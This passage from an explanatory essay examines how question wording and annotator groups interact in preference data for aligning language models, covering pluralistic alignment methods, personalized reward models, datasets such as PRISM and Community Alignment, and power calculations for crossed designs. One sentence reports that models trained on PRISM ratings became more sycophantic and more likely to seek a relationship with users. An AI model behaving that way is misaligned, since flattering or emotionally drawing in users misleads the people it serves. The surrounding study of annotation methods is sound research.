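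Their first metric, monotonic precision area, measures whether each step up the scale means more. If a group uses the scale this way, the share of unsafe images should be higher among those it scored 2 than among those it scored 1, and so on. The metric rewards these increases and penalizes decreases. Their second metric, weighted recall area, measures how well scores separate unsafe images from safe ones:

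$$\text{weighted recall area} = \sum_s P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe})$$

This sum is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures.

Both metrics also depend on how annotators use the scale. In an invented example, Anna and Ben see exactly the same severity in an equal number of safe and unsafe images:

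| Severity they see | Safe images | Unsafe images | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 4 | 4 |

Anna's weighted recall area is 0.85, and Ben's is lower, at 0.63, because Ben gives more ties. Their monotonic precision areas are 0.83 and 0.10. Ben's precision area is very low entirely because Ben uses only the ends of the scale. Mishra and colleagues list response bias as one possible cause of a low result and advise checking how often a group uses each score.

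They applied the metrics to a public dataset of AI-generated images, which annotators from five ethnic groups had scored from 0 to 4. They grouped the annotators by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, such as young Latinx men. With the experts as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, but their weighted recall areas were similar to those of other groups. These two groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others, but their higher scores less reliably indicated greater severity as the experts' guidelines define it.

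When the other annotators were the reference, the Black groups came last on both metrics. Both analyses used the same scores, so a change in perception or scale use can't explain why different groups came last. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may reflect the experiences of historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's judgment does. A low result therefore shows that a group's scores don't fit a particular standard, not that its members are less able to recognize harm.

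Comparing content types gives some evidence about response styles. The table shows each ethnic group's monotonic precision area, with the experts as the reference.

| Annotators | Sexual images | Violent images | Images showing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

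Latinx annotators had the lowest result for sexual images but the second highest for violent images and for bias. If they used the scale unusually for all content, their results should have been low in every column. Their low result for sexual images more likely reflects how they judge such images, or how they use the scale for that subject. East Asian annotators had below-average results in all three columns, so a general response style is harder to rule out for them.

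The same uncertainty affects a larger dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. An earlier analysis found that religious annotators tended to give these comments higher toxicity scores. Mishra and colleagues add that groups for whom religion is important had lower monotonic precision areas, with the other annotators as the reference. These annotators may find different things toxic, or they may give high scores to mildly toxic comments as well as severe ones.

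Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that statistical methods alone cannot explain why groups differ, and recommend combining their metrics with qualitative research. For the picture of the stubbed toe, that would mean asking the East Asian women what they meant by a rating of 4.

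## What pluralistic alignment does with wording effects

If a developer averages all annotators' harm scores, the high scores that East Asian women gave the stubbed-toe picture will mostly disappear. Supporters of pluralistic alignment want to keep such differences between groups, but methods that do so also keep differences that come from the wording of the question, and some enlarge them.

### Three forms of pluralism

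Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a language model to reflect varied views:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Developers could find this range by surveying people, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support.
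- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. Human annotators, or reward models trained for each perspective, can judge how faithfully it does so. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also puts personalization in this category.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Developers can check this against an opinion poll.

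In the invented receive/avoid example, 60% of each group's choices favor the short answer A when the question uses "receive". When it uses "avoid", the share favoring A falls to 30% in group 2. The table shows what each form of pluralism would do with these data if group 2 made up 30% of the pool.

| Form | Data from "receive" | Data from "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Overton, keeping answers with at least 10% support | Presents both answers | Presents both answers |
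| Steerable, from group 2's perspective | Favors A | Favors B |
| Distributional, for the whole pool | Gives A 60% of the time | Gives A 51% of the time |

Overton pluralism limits this error, because a wording effect matters only if it moves an answer's support across the threshold. Views held mainly by a minority are the most likely to cross it. Suppose only group 2 supports some third answer, with 60% of its members in favor under one wording and 30% under another. Support in the whole pool would be 18% or 9%, so the second wording would remove the answer from the window. Large wording effects can also remove popular answers. In the 1985 General Social Survey, a 20% threshold would have admitted the view that the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor" but not the same view about "welfare".

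Sorensen and colleagues worry that presenting several answers may create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each one has. Those support figures would again depend on wording. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several answers directly, which removes the need for a separate system to assemble them. A mistake about which answers are reasonable could therefore end up in the model itself.

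Steerable pluralism passes on group 2's whole reaction to the wording, but only to people who ask for group 2's perspective. The usual check would miss this error if the reward model that judges faithfulness learned from the same "avoid" data, because it would score a cautious answer highly. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined perspectives can turn into stereotypes, and a reaction to a single word could easily become part of a stereotype.

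Distributional pluralism spreads the error to everyone who uses the model, in proportion to group 2's share of the population, but it could also expose the error. Sorensen and colleagues define the match for a given prompt, so a model trained on both wordings should reproduce 60% for "receive" and 30% for "avoid" when it answers as group 2. Anyone who asked it both questions would see the difference. If the poll used only one wording, a model that copied the wording effect would score better than one that avoided it.

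### Separate reward models and the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model can't adequately represent diverse preferences, and propose learning several. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which type of preference produced the data and refitting each type's reward model.

This procedure could classify different reactions to wording as different types of people. Across many comparisons like the one about wine and ibuprofen, everyone would choose similarly under "receive", so the algorithm would find one type. Under "avoid", it would find a cautious type and a less cautious one. Running it separately on data from each wording could reveal the error, because it would find two types under only one wording.

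Chakraborty and colleagues then train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \big[\text{average reward of group } g \text{ under policy } \pi\big]$$

where a policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing responses. *MPO* (2025) notes that the final policy therefore gives priority to the reward on which it performs worst. If a wording effect has distorted that reward, it gains far more influence than it would have in an average.

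In the example, suppose that each group's rewards for the two answers average zero. With data from "receive", both groups prefer A, so the best policy always gives A. With data from "avoid", group 1 still prefers A but group 2 prefers B, so giving either answer more than half the time puts one group below zero. The best policy for the worst-off group is then to give each answer half the time. A single reward model trained on the 70/30 pool would still score A slightly higher, and without the penalty its policy would always give A. Group 2's reaction would have the same effect on the max-min policy even if it supplied only 3% of the annotators.

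The even split also depends on the zero point chosen for each group's rewards. Preference data determine only the differences between rewards, so someone has to decide how one group's reward compares with another's. Setting the reward for each group's less preferred answer to zero instead makes the best policy give A about two-thirds of the time.

### Learning from one person's ratings

A model trained only on one person's ratings would confine the error to that person, but few people supply enough ratings for this. Developers therefore combine individual data with everyone else's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used a method that gives each user a profile made of shared components:

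$$e_i = \sum_k w_{ik} v_k$$

Here $e_i$ is the profile of user $i$, the components $v_k$ come from everyone's data, and the weights $w_{ik}$ are specific to the user. If many people react to "avoid" in the same way, one component may come to represent caution. A new rating could then increase someone's weight on that component and make the model more cautious with them on subjects they have never rated. Training also produces a generic profile for people who have given no ratings, and the error can spread through that profile too.

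Kirk and colleagues invited 530 participants in the original PRISM study, from 52 countries, to return two years later. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: one with a personal profile, one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, an ordinary model, and one given a description of them in its prompt. They preferred the first two, which were trained on PRISM ratings, but the personal profile added little to pooled training. Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

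Asking the same people again could expose some wording effects, especially because Kirk and colleagues collected rankings and hypothetical payments as well as ratings. A model that did well only on the measure used in training would be suspect. But the preference slider again ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so a person's habitual reaction to those labels would look like a lasting preference.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, help explain the small gain. They used the original PRISM data to estimate how much each person's ratings depended on features such as length and formatting. People differed in lasting ways, but most had only about six conversations, and estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of just 0.021. A pooled model correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of responses it had not seen. Adding personal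 information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. With so little data per person, a developer would struggle to distinguish someone's values from their reaction to a question.

### The Community Alignment dataset

All of these methods need data that can reveal differences between people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that most datasets can't do this because the responses people choose from are too similar. If one user wants religious comfort after a death and another wants secular advice, a choice among four secular responses can't reveal that difference.

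The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four short responses to each. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The model also wrote the other three to differ on a dimension of values, and the researchers selected one balanced response and one from each extreme. Most sets of responses differed on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either traditional versus secular-rational values or survival (security) versus self-expression values. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into the other languages.

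To compare people with models, the researchers scored each chosen response 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores. People's scores varied widely within every country but were similar across countries. The English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, and covered only 41% of people's scores. Four responses from one model included no traditional response, or no survival-oriented one, between 60% and 80% of the time.

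The survey is weaker evidence of lasting differences between people. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually resembled one of the extremes, which gave that side two options. But if the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, an American's score on each would be based on only about three choices. People choosing at random among the three remaining responses would then have scores centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the variation was stable. The 41% figure has the same weakness, and it does not reflect that Americans usually chose the default.

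In a separate experiment, the researchers had one model write four responses at once, instructing it to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They then tried to train models toward particular values, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred responses. A small Llama model trained to favor traditional values beat its original version 56% of the time when the training used PRISM's responses and 81% of the time when it used the more varied ones. The judge was the same in both cases, so the choice of responses alone greatly affected what the model could learn.

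Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on identical material. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, and researchers can use these explanations to look for differences in how people understood the task.

Neither the survey nor the dataset includes a test of wording. In the one set of instructions they published, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. That removes one ambiguity, but every annotator read the instructions in English, including those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese. In India, survey participants read responses in Hindi or English, whichever they preferred, and the dataset's annotators worked in the one they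 knew better. A difference between Hindi and English readers could therefore come from the language or from the people who use it. The same problem affects the 26-point gap between Americans and Indians in choosing the default response.

### Reading a group's values off a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions seven public reward models favor. For each question in an American opinion survey, Elle gave the model the question with each possible answer and recorded the scores. The share assigned to answer $c$ is

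$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

With two answers, this gives the same result as the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared these shares with each group's survey answers to get an alignment score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match.

Overall alignment depended mostly on the model, but the order of the 60 demographic groups by alignment was similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). Alignment was highest for people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group barely improved alignment.

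A model can have a high alignment score without having learned a group's values. Suppose a model has no opinion and gives each of four ordered answers a 25% share. A group that splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% would have an alignment of 0.95 with this model, while a group that splits 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% would have 0.70. Models with weak opinions will therefore seem to agree most with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Answers may be spread out because members disagree or because they answer carelessly. This effect might explain part of the consistent ranking.

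The survey's wording also affects the comparison between models and groups. If a question about "welfare" makes one group more negative, the model's measured alignment with that group will change even if the model's scores don't. Elle checked the format of one question, about whether robots will take over people's jobs, and found that changing the layout and order of the answers didn't alter how the model ranked them. The check didn't cover how people respond to such changes. Asking both people and models reworded questions would show whether a group's apparent agreement with a model holds when the wording changes.

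### What people say they want and what they reward

Researchers can also ask people what they value and compare their answers with their ratings. Before rating any responses, PRISM participants said how important seven qualities, such as being factual or safe, were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether 1,396 of these participants gave higher ratings to responses with the qualities they had said mattered most. The result depended on how the researchers measured those qualities.

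| Measure of each quality | Link between priorities and ratings |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceived responses | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The link is the average number of extra rating points that a response one standard deviation higher in a quality gets from a person whose relative priority for that quality is also one standard deviation higher. The first and last results differ significantly, but the middle one doesn't differ significantly from either.

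Most of the single features were poor measures. The number of cautious phrases, for example, was almost unrelated to whether participants thought a response was safe. A researcher who used only this first measure would conclude that people don't reward what they say they value. General quality doesn't explain the last result, because when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the link averaged −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same analysis. Part of the advantage may still come from averaging many people's perceptions, which reduces noise.

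The study is observational and didn't reword the questions about priorities. PRISM did randomize their order, but order changed the answers by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall. The results are still relevant to wording effects because much of the mismatch between people's stated values and their ratings seems to depend on the researchers' choice of measure. The mismatch therefore may not mean that the ratings are unreliable. If the measure fits one group's idea of "helpful" better than another's, the second group could wrongly appear less consistent.

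### Four positions on disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues hold that variation between people is information, and that standard training treats it as noise by fitting an average preference. They also report early evidence that such training makes models less representative of the spread of human views. Nobody can recover individual answers from an average, so a developer has a reason to record disagreement even without knowing its cause. That reason doesn't justify treating every difference in answers as a difference in values. If the developer keeps the answers but discards the wording of the question, later researchers won't be able to separate differences in values from effects of the wording.

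In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that validating the measurements logically comes before combining them. If two people disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the developer should improve the question, but if they have different values, personalized models may be appropriate. Critics can reply that repeated and reworded questions cost money, and that existing methods already produce useful models. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that even a small set of repeated items would help, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering by consistency improves reward models. Filtering also makes a group less represented when it contains far more inconsistent choosers than another, as in the carbon tax study.

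Some psychologists would question whether there is always a preference to validate. If people construct their preferences as they answer, every wording helps to create the answer and none is neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this view when they describe human values as a moving target, partly formed by the questions people are asked. The view is most convincing for unfamiliar or contested subjects. In PluriHarms, annotators were much more consistent about Goldman Sachs executives' education than about reactor controls. Even if no wording is neutral, some wordings are better than others. The rewritten mortality figures, for example, were better than the ones that some students in Milan added up wrongly.

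Others may think that wording is a minor problem compared with ignoring minorities. Zhang and colleagues give good support for this view, since no wording can reveal a preference for a response that nobody offers. Coppock and colleagues' finding that most groups react alike to survey experiments also supports it. A developer who still trains one model on pooled data from a narrow set of annotators probably needs more varied annotators and responses more urgently than better wording.

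That ordering becomes harder to defend once the developer adopts methods that protect minorities. Pooling diluted group 2's reaction to "avoid", but under the max-min policy that reaction changed half of the answers that everyone received. Group 2 would gain nothing from this if its members really preferred the short answer.

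## Designing annotator pools and questions together

A developer who suspects that the word "avoid" causes group 2's caution has to vary the question as well as the people to find out. Recruiting more members of group 2 would only make the estimate for that one question more precise. Adding other groups wouldn't isolate the wording's effect either, because each group contributes one observed result and two unknowns: what the group values and how the wording affects it. With 20 groups and one wording, the developer has 20 results and 40 unknowns.

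### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every group judges the same pairs of responses, and chance decides which of two wordings each annotator sees. The developer randomizes within each group, so that half of group 1 and half of group 2 see each wording. The wording's effect on a group is the difference between its results under the two wordings. The group-dependent part is the difference between those effects:

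$$\big[P_{2,\text{receive}} - P_{2,\text{avoid}}\big] - \big[P_{1,\text{receive}} - P_{1,\text{avoid}}\big]$$

In the invented example, this is (60 − 30) − (60 − 60) = 30 points.

To combine many pairs, the developer needs an outcome that means the same thing in each, such as choosing the more cautious response. Someone has to mark the more cautious response in each pair before seeing the annotators' choices. The developer also needs many pairs, because a wording may affect choices on medical questions but not on requests for poems. When Broukhim and colleagues compared reading with listening, the direction of the effect varied between prompts.

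### Interviews, translation and published instructions

Random assignment can show that two wordings produce different answers, but not that people understand them as the same question. Before collecting data, the developer can ask about ten people from each group to restate the question in their own words and explain a few of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues list these cognitive interviews among the ways to find differences in interpretation that consistency checks miss. If a fifth of a group misreads the question, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten interviewees from that group will misread it.

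If one group takes "avoid" to mean "could hurt someone" and the other takes it to mean "would annoy me", the developer should rewrite the question. Asking annotators for written explanations is a cheaper way to check, but it doesn't allow follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues had people review annotators' explanations as part of their quality control.

Translation can create a false group difference. If the German word for "avoid" is stronger than the English one, German annotators will seem more sensitive to framing. A second translator can translate both German framings back into English without seeing the originals, but this may not reveal a difference in tone, so the developer also needs to interview speakers of each language. Where many annotators are bilingual, as in India, the developer can also assign the language at random, which separates the effect of language from differences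 between the people who prefer each one.

Publishing the exact instructions lets others repeat the test with different wording. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants chose the answer they would "prefer to receive", so another team could rerun the study by asking which answer participants would "avoid".

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators followed a separate guideline for each pair, which a language model drafted and people checked. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, whose original annotators may have answered many different questions. In a dataset like this, each judgment needs its own record of the wording, language, response order and annotator.

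### Asking the same people again

The developer can measure ordinary inconsistency by asking annotators to judge some pairs again a few days later, half with the original wording and half with the other.

Suppose someone chooses A with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under the other, and answers independently each time. Averaged over the two wordings, the chance of a changed answer when the wording stays the same is $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$. When the wording changes, it is $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. The difference is

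$$\text{extra changes} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If a group changes 32% of its answers when a question is repeated with the same wording and 40% when the wording changes, the average squared shift in members' probability of choosing A is 0.08. A typical individual shift is therefore about 28 percentage points. If the group's overall result doesn't move, the wording must be pushing some members toward A and others toward B. An experiment that shows each person only one wording can't detect these opposing shifts.

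Memory could inflate the estimate, since people may find it easier to repeat an earlier answer when the question looks the same. The test also needs about 560 repeated judgments of each kind to distinguish 40% from 32%, whereas *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 in all.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a test at the 5% level. The true effect then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). For choices near 50%, each judgment has a standard deviation of 0.5. If half of $N$ independent judgments use each wording, the standard error of the wording's effect is $1/\sqrt{N}$. The difference in that effect between two equal groups has a standard error twice as large, $2/\sqrt{N}$, because it compares four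 quarters of the data instead of two halves. The required numbers are therefore

$$\left(\frac{2.8}{0.10}\right)^2 = 784, \qquad \left(\frac{5.6}{0.10}\right)^2 = 3{,}136, \qquad \left(\frac{5.6}{0.05}\right)^2 = 12{,}544$$

for a 10-point framing effect, a 10-point difference in that effect between two groups, and a 5-point difference.

The last number is 16 times the first, which is the ratio in Gelman's title. A study with 784 judgments would have a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point difference. If the result were statistically significant, the estimated difference would average about 17 points, more than three times the true difference.

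The number of judgments needed depends on how the effect differs between groups. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that are weaker in one group from those that disappear or reverse. In the receive/avoid example, the effect disappears in group 1, so the two groups' effects differ by 30 points, and detecting that difference takes about 350 judgments. If a wording moved one group up by 10 points and the other down by 10, the overall effect would be zero, but 784 judgments would be enough to detect the difference between the groups.

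The calculation also assumes equal numbers of judgments from each group. If group 2 supplied only 10% of the judgments, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 8,700 judgments in total instead of 3,136. A developer should therefore recruit extra members of small groups for the test, and can weight their judgments back to their usual share when estimating results for the whole population.

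### Many judgments from each annotator

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because someone who prefers caution on one pair will often prefer it on the next. If each annotator sees one wording and makes $m$ judgments, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, according to Zhang and colleagues. The table assumes a correlation of 0.05 and gives the number of annotators in brackets.

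| Effect to detect | Independent judgments | With 19 per annotator | With 67 per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point framing effect | 784 | 1,490 (78) | 3,371 (50) |
| 10-point difference between groups | 3,136 | 5,958 (314) | 13,485 (201) |
| 5-point difference between groups | 12,544 | 23,834 (1,254) | 53,939 (805) |

Extra judgments from the same people eventually add almost no statistical power. Detecting a 10-point difference between groups takes at least 157 annotators (3,136 × 0.05), and a 5-point difference at least 627, however many judgments each person makes.

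Showing each annotator both wordings, one in each half of the task, is more efficient because the person's general leaning cancels out. If everyone in a group reacted alike, about 2,980 judgments would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between groups. But Goldin and Reck cite evidence that the order in which people see two frames can affect their choices. The developer should therefore vary the order and check whether the first halves alone give a similar result.

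### Are existing datasets large enough?

Bai and colleagues' data contain 169,352 comparisons by only 115 annotators. If judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, these comparisons are equivalent to about 2,270 independent judgments, too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference between groups. PRISM, with 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, is just large enough to detect a 5-point difference between two equal groups. Community Alignment, which has more than twice as many annotators and eight times as many comparisons as PRISM, is easily large enough.

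Datasets for single countries can be large enough too. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with values in different countries, has 18,096 rows for India and 18,157 for Brazil. It also reports that Community Alignment has 53,988 Indian and 32,648 Brazilian rows, counting only prompts that annotators wrote themselves. These rows don't provide the shared pairs that a crossed design needs, because annotators wrote different prompts. Community Alignment's shared prompts would have provided more than 25,000 suitable judgments if the researchers had randomized the wording.

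Making a dataset larger doesn't help by itself. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs, but in the first stage people checked only part of the data, and language models labeled other pairs using similar human-labeled examples as a guide. A later stage covered tens of millions of pairs without any human annotation. If the wording of the guidelines had influenced the people, the models could have reproduced that effect across a much larger dataset, and counting their labels as independent human judgments would greatly overstate the evidence.

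### What a consistency filter removes

After a test finds a wording effect, keeping only annotators who give the same answer under both wordings could partly filter the pool by political party. Based on the estimated shares of consistent choosers in Study 2 of *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, this would remove about 32% of Republicans, 26% of Independents and 2% of Democrats. With Study 1's party mix, Republicans would fall from 25% to 21% of the pool and Democrats would rise from 38% to 46%.

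Other filters may be less one-sided. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, though removing the less consistent half still changed some majority labels. Developers can't know in advance whether a filter will affect groups unevenly, so reporting how many people or judgments it removes from each group is useful. This also applies to routine quality checks, which removed 151 of the 972 judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

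Strict filters also remove people whose answers vary for reasons other than wording. If annotators give the same answer to the same question twice only 68% of the time, just 15% will be consistent on all five reworded pairs, even if the wording has no effect. The filter should therefore account for how often each person changes answers when the wording stays the same.

Mishra and colleagues suggest selecting, from within every group, the annotators whose scores best reflect severity, and write that their metrics are not meant for excluding groups. Filtering within each party would similarly preserve the party mix, but the Republicans who remained might not represent those removed.

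### Comparing the remedies

The airline ticket data show how much the choice of remedy matters. The table gives the estimated percentage who prefer the more expensive ticket, again using Study 1's party mix for the whole sample.

| Remedy | Republicans | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Use only "tax" | 26% | 44% |
| Use only "offset" | 58% | 62% |
| Average the two wordings | 42% | 53% |
| Keep only consistent choosers | 38% | 54% |
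| Keep consistent choosers and restore the party mix | 38% | 52% |
| Report bounds | 26–58% | 44–62% |

Weighting restores the party mix by counting each consistent Republican about 1.5 times. Goldin and Reck's version estimates the preferences of consistent choosers with each combination of traits, then weights the combinations to match the population. This works only if consistent and inconsistent people with the same traits have the same preferences. In the table, weighting changes the whole-sample result by less than 2 points and leaves the Republican figure unchanged, because it adds no information about how inconsistent Republicans differ from consistent ones.

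Averaging keeps every annotator in the sample, but it pulls the result toward 50%, which can change a decision. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Or suppose a developer blocks a response if two-thirds of annotators call it harmful. If 70% of consistent annotators call it harmful, but 40% of the pool answers according to the wording, the average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, and the response isn't blocked.

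Reporting bounds shows the uncertainty. Here the bounds of 44–62% include 50%, so the data don't show whether a majority of the whole sample prefers the costlier ticket. These bounds assume that the wording moves everyone in the same direction. Goldin and Reck show that without this assumption, a majority could choose one option under both wordings even though a majority prefers the other. For example, if 40% choose A under one wording and 45% under the other, the two groups might not overlap, and as many as 85% of the pool might prefer A.

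Goldin and Reck also suggest learning about some of the inconsistent people by randomly varying something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they want. The table gives invented figures for such an experiment.

| Annotators | Choose A under "receive" | Choose A under "avoid" | Consistently choose A | Consistently choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
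| Unhurried | 58% | 40% | 40% | 42% |

Extra time makes another 12% of the pool consistent, including 10% of the pool who prefer A. About 83% of the newly consistent annotators therefore prefer A. This estimate does not directly cover annotators who remain inconsistent, and it would be wrong if extra time also changed what people want.

A developer who has to train one model may still need to pick one wording. The best wording is usually the one closest to how people will use the result. If a company wants to predict sales of tickets that will carry a legally required "carbon tax", it needs answers about a tax, even if the word puts people off. If it wants to know whether people support charging for pollution under any name, neither label is enough and it should report the bounds. The developer should make this choice before seeing the results, because a later choice could favor the answer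 the developer prefers.

### Which groups to sample

The annotation's purpose should also determine who the annotators are. If their job is to apply the designers' policy, Coyne argues, the developer should choose people likely to reproduce the designers' judgments and test them against answers the designers wrote. If they provide evidence about a technical fact, they need expertise. If they represent the public, the pool should be random or representative, and low agreement isn't a sign of bad data. One product may need all three kinds of annotator, so Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts, each with its own questions and pool.

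A developer who wants a representative pool has to decide which differences between people to cover. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared answers from ten language models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how closely each person agreed with each model on questions about values and opinions. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as 15 social and demographic traits explained together, including education, income and religion. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%.

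When Wightman and colleagues weighted the countries to have the same mix of traits, the gaps between countries barely changed. A developer therefore can't replace a sample from several countries with a demographically varied sample from one. Developers also can't ignore differences within each country. The best balance between variety across countries and variety within them depends on the subject. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models.

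These results concern agreement with language models, not sensitivity to wording. But the human answers come from the European Social Survey, which also contains a small crossed experiment. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of three questions about action on climate change. One version used a scale from 0 to 10, and another used a five-point scale that began with "very likely". Wightman and colleagues combined the versions, so they did not report whether the format affected some groups more than others.

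Anyone with the survey data could check whether the effect of switching between two versions differs between groups. An average country has about 560 respondents per version, enough to detect a difference of about 12 points between two countries. Dividing the whole survey into two equal groups, for example by education, would reduce the detectable difference to about 3 points. Both estimates assume the analyst can match the two versions' scales, for example by counting everyone above the midpoint as saying "likely".

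A developer testing a wording should choose groups for whom the words may have different associations, such as speakers of different languages or, for "tax", supporters of different parties. It is best to name one or two comparisons in advance, to limit false positives, and to record traits such as education and age that might explain an apparent party difference.

### The cost objection and a smaller test

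The strongest practical objection is that all this costs money and may find nothing. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. Detecting a 10-point group difference would take 13,485 judgments, with 67 per annotator. If each judgment takes three minutes, they would cost between about $19,000 and $61,000 at those rates. Coppock and colleagues' results suggest that most groups would react alike. The same money could pay for more varied annotators or responses.

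For a developer who is already collecting preference data, however, most of those judgments aren't an extra expense. The 13,485 judgments amount to less than 6% of Community Alignment, and randomly assigning a second wording to that part of the project would have cost little. The additional costs are interviews, translation and repeated judgments. A less obvious drawback is that, if the wording matters, some of the judgments will be answers to a question the developer didn't intend to use for training.

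With a small budget, a developer could use two wordings, two groups named in advance and 80 annotators who make 19 judgments each. At the same pay and speed, this would cost about $2,100 to $6,800. Asking each annotator to repeat five pairs a few days later would add $560 to $1,800 and give a rough estimate of ordinary inconsistency. Ten interviews per group would help catch common misreadings.

At a correlation of 0.05, this test could detect a 10-point framing effect overall. Its estimate of the difference between groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points. An estimate near zero would be strong evidence against a 30-point difference like the one in the receive/avoid example, but a 10-point difference would remain possible.
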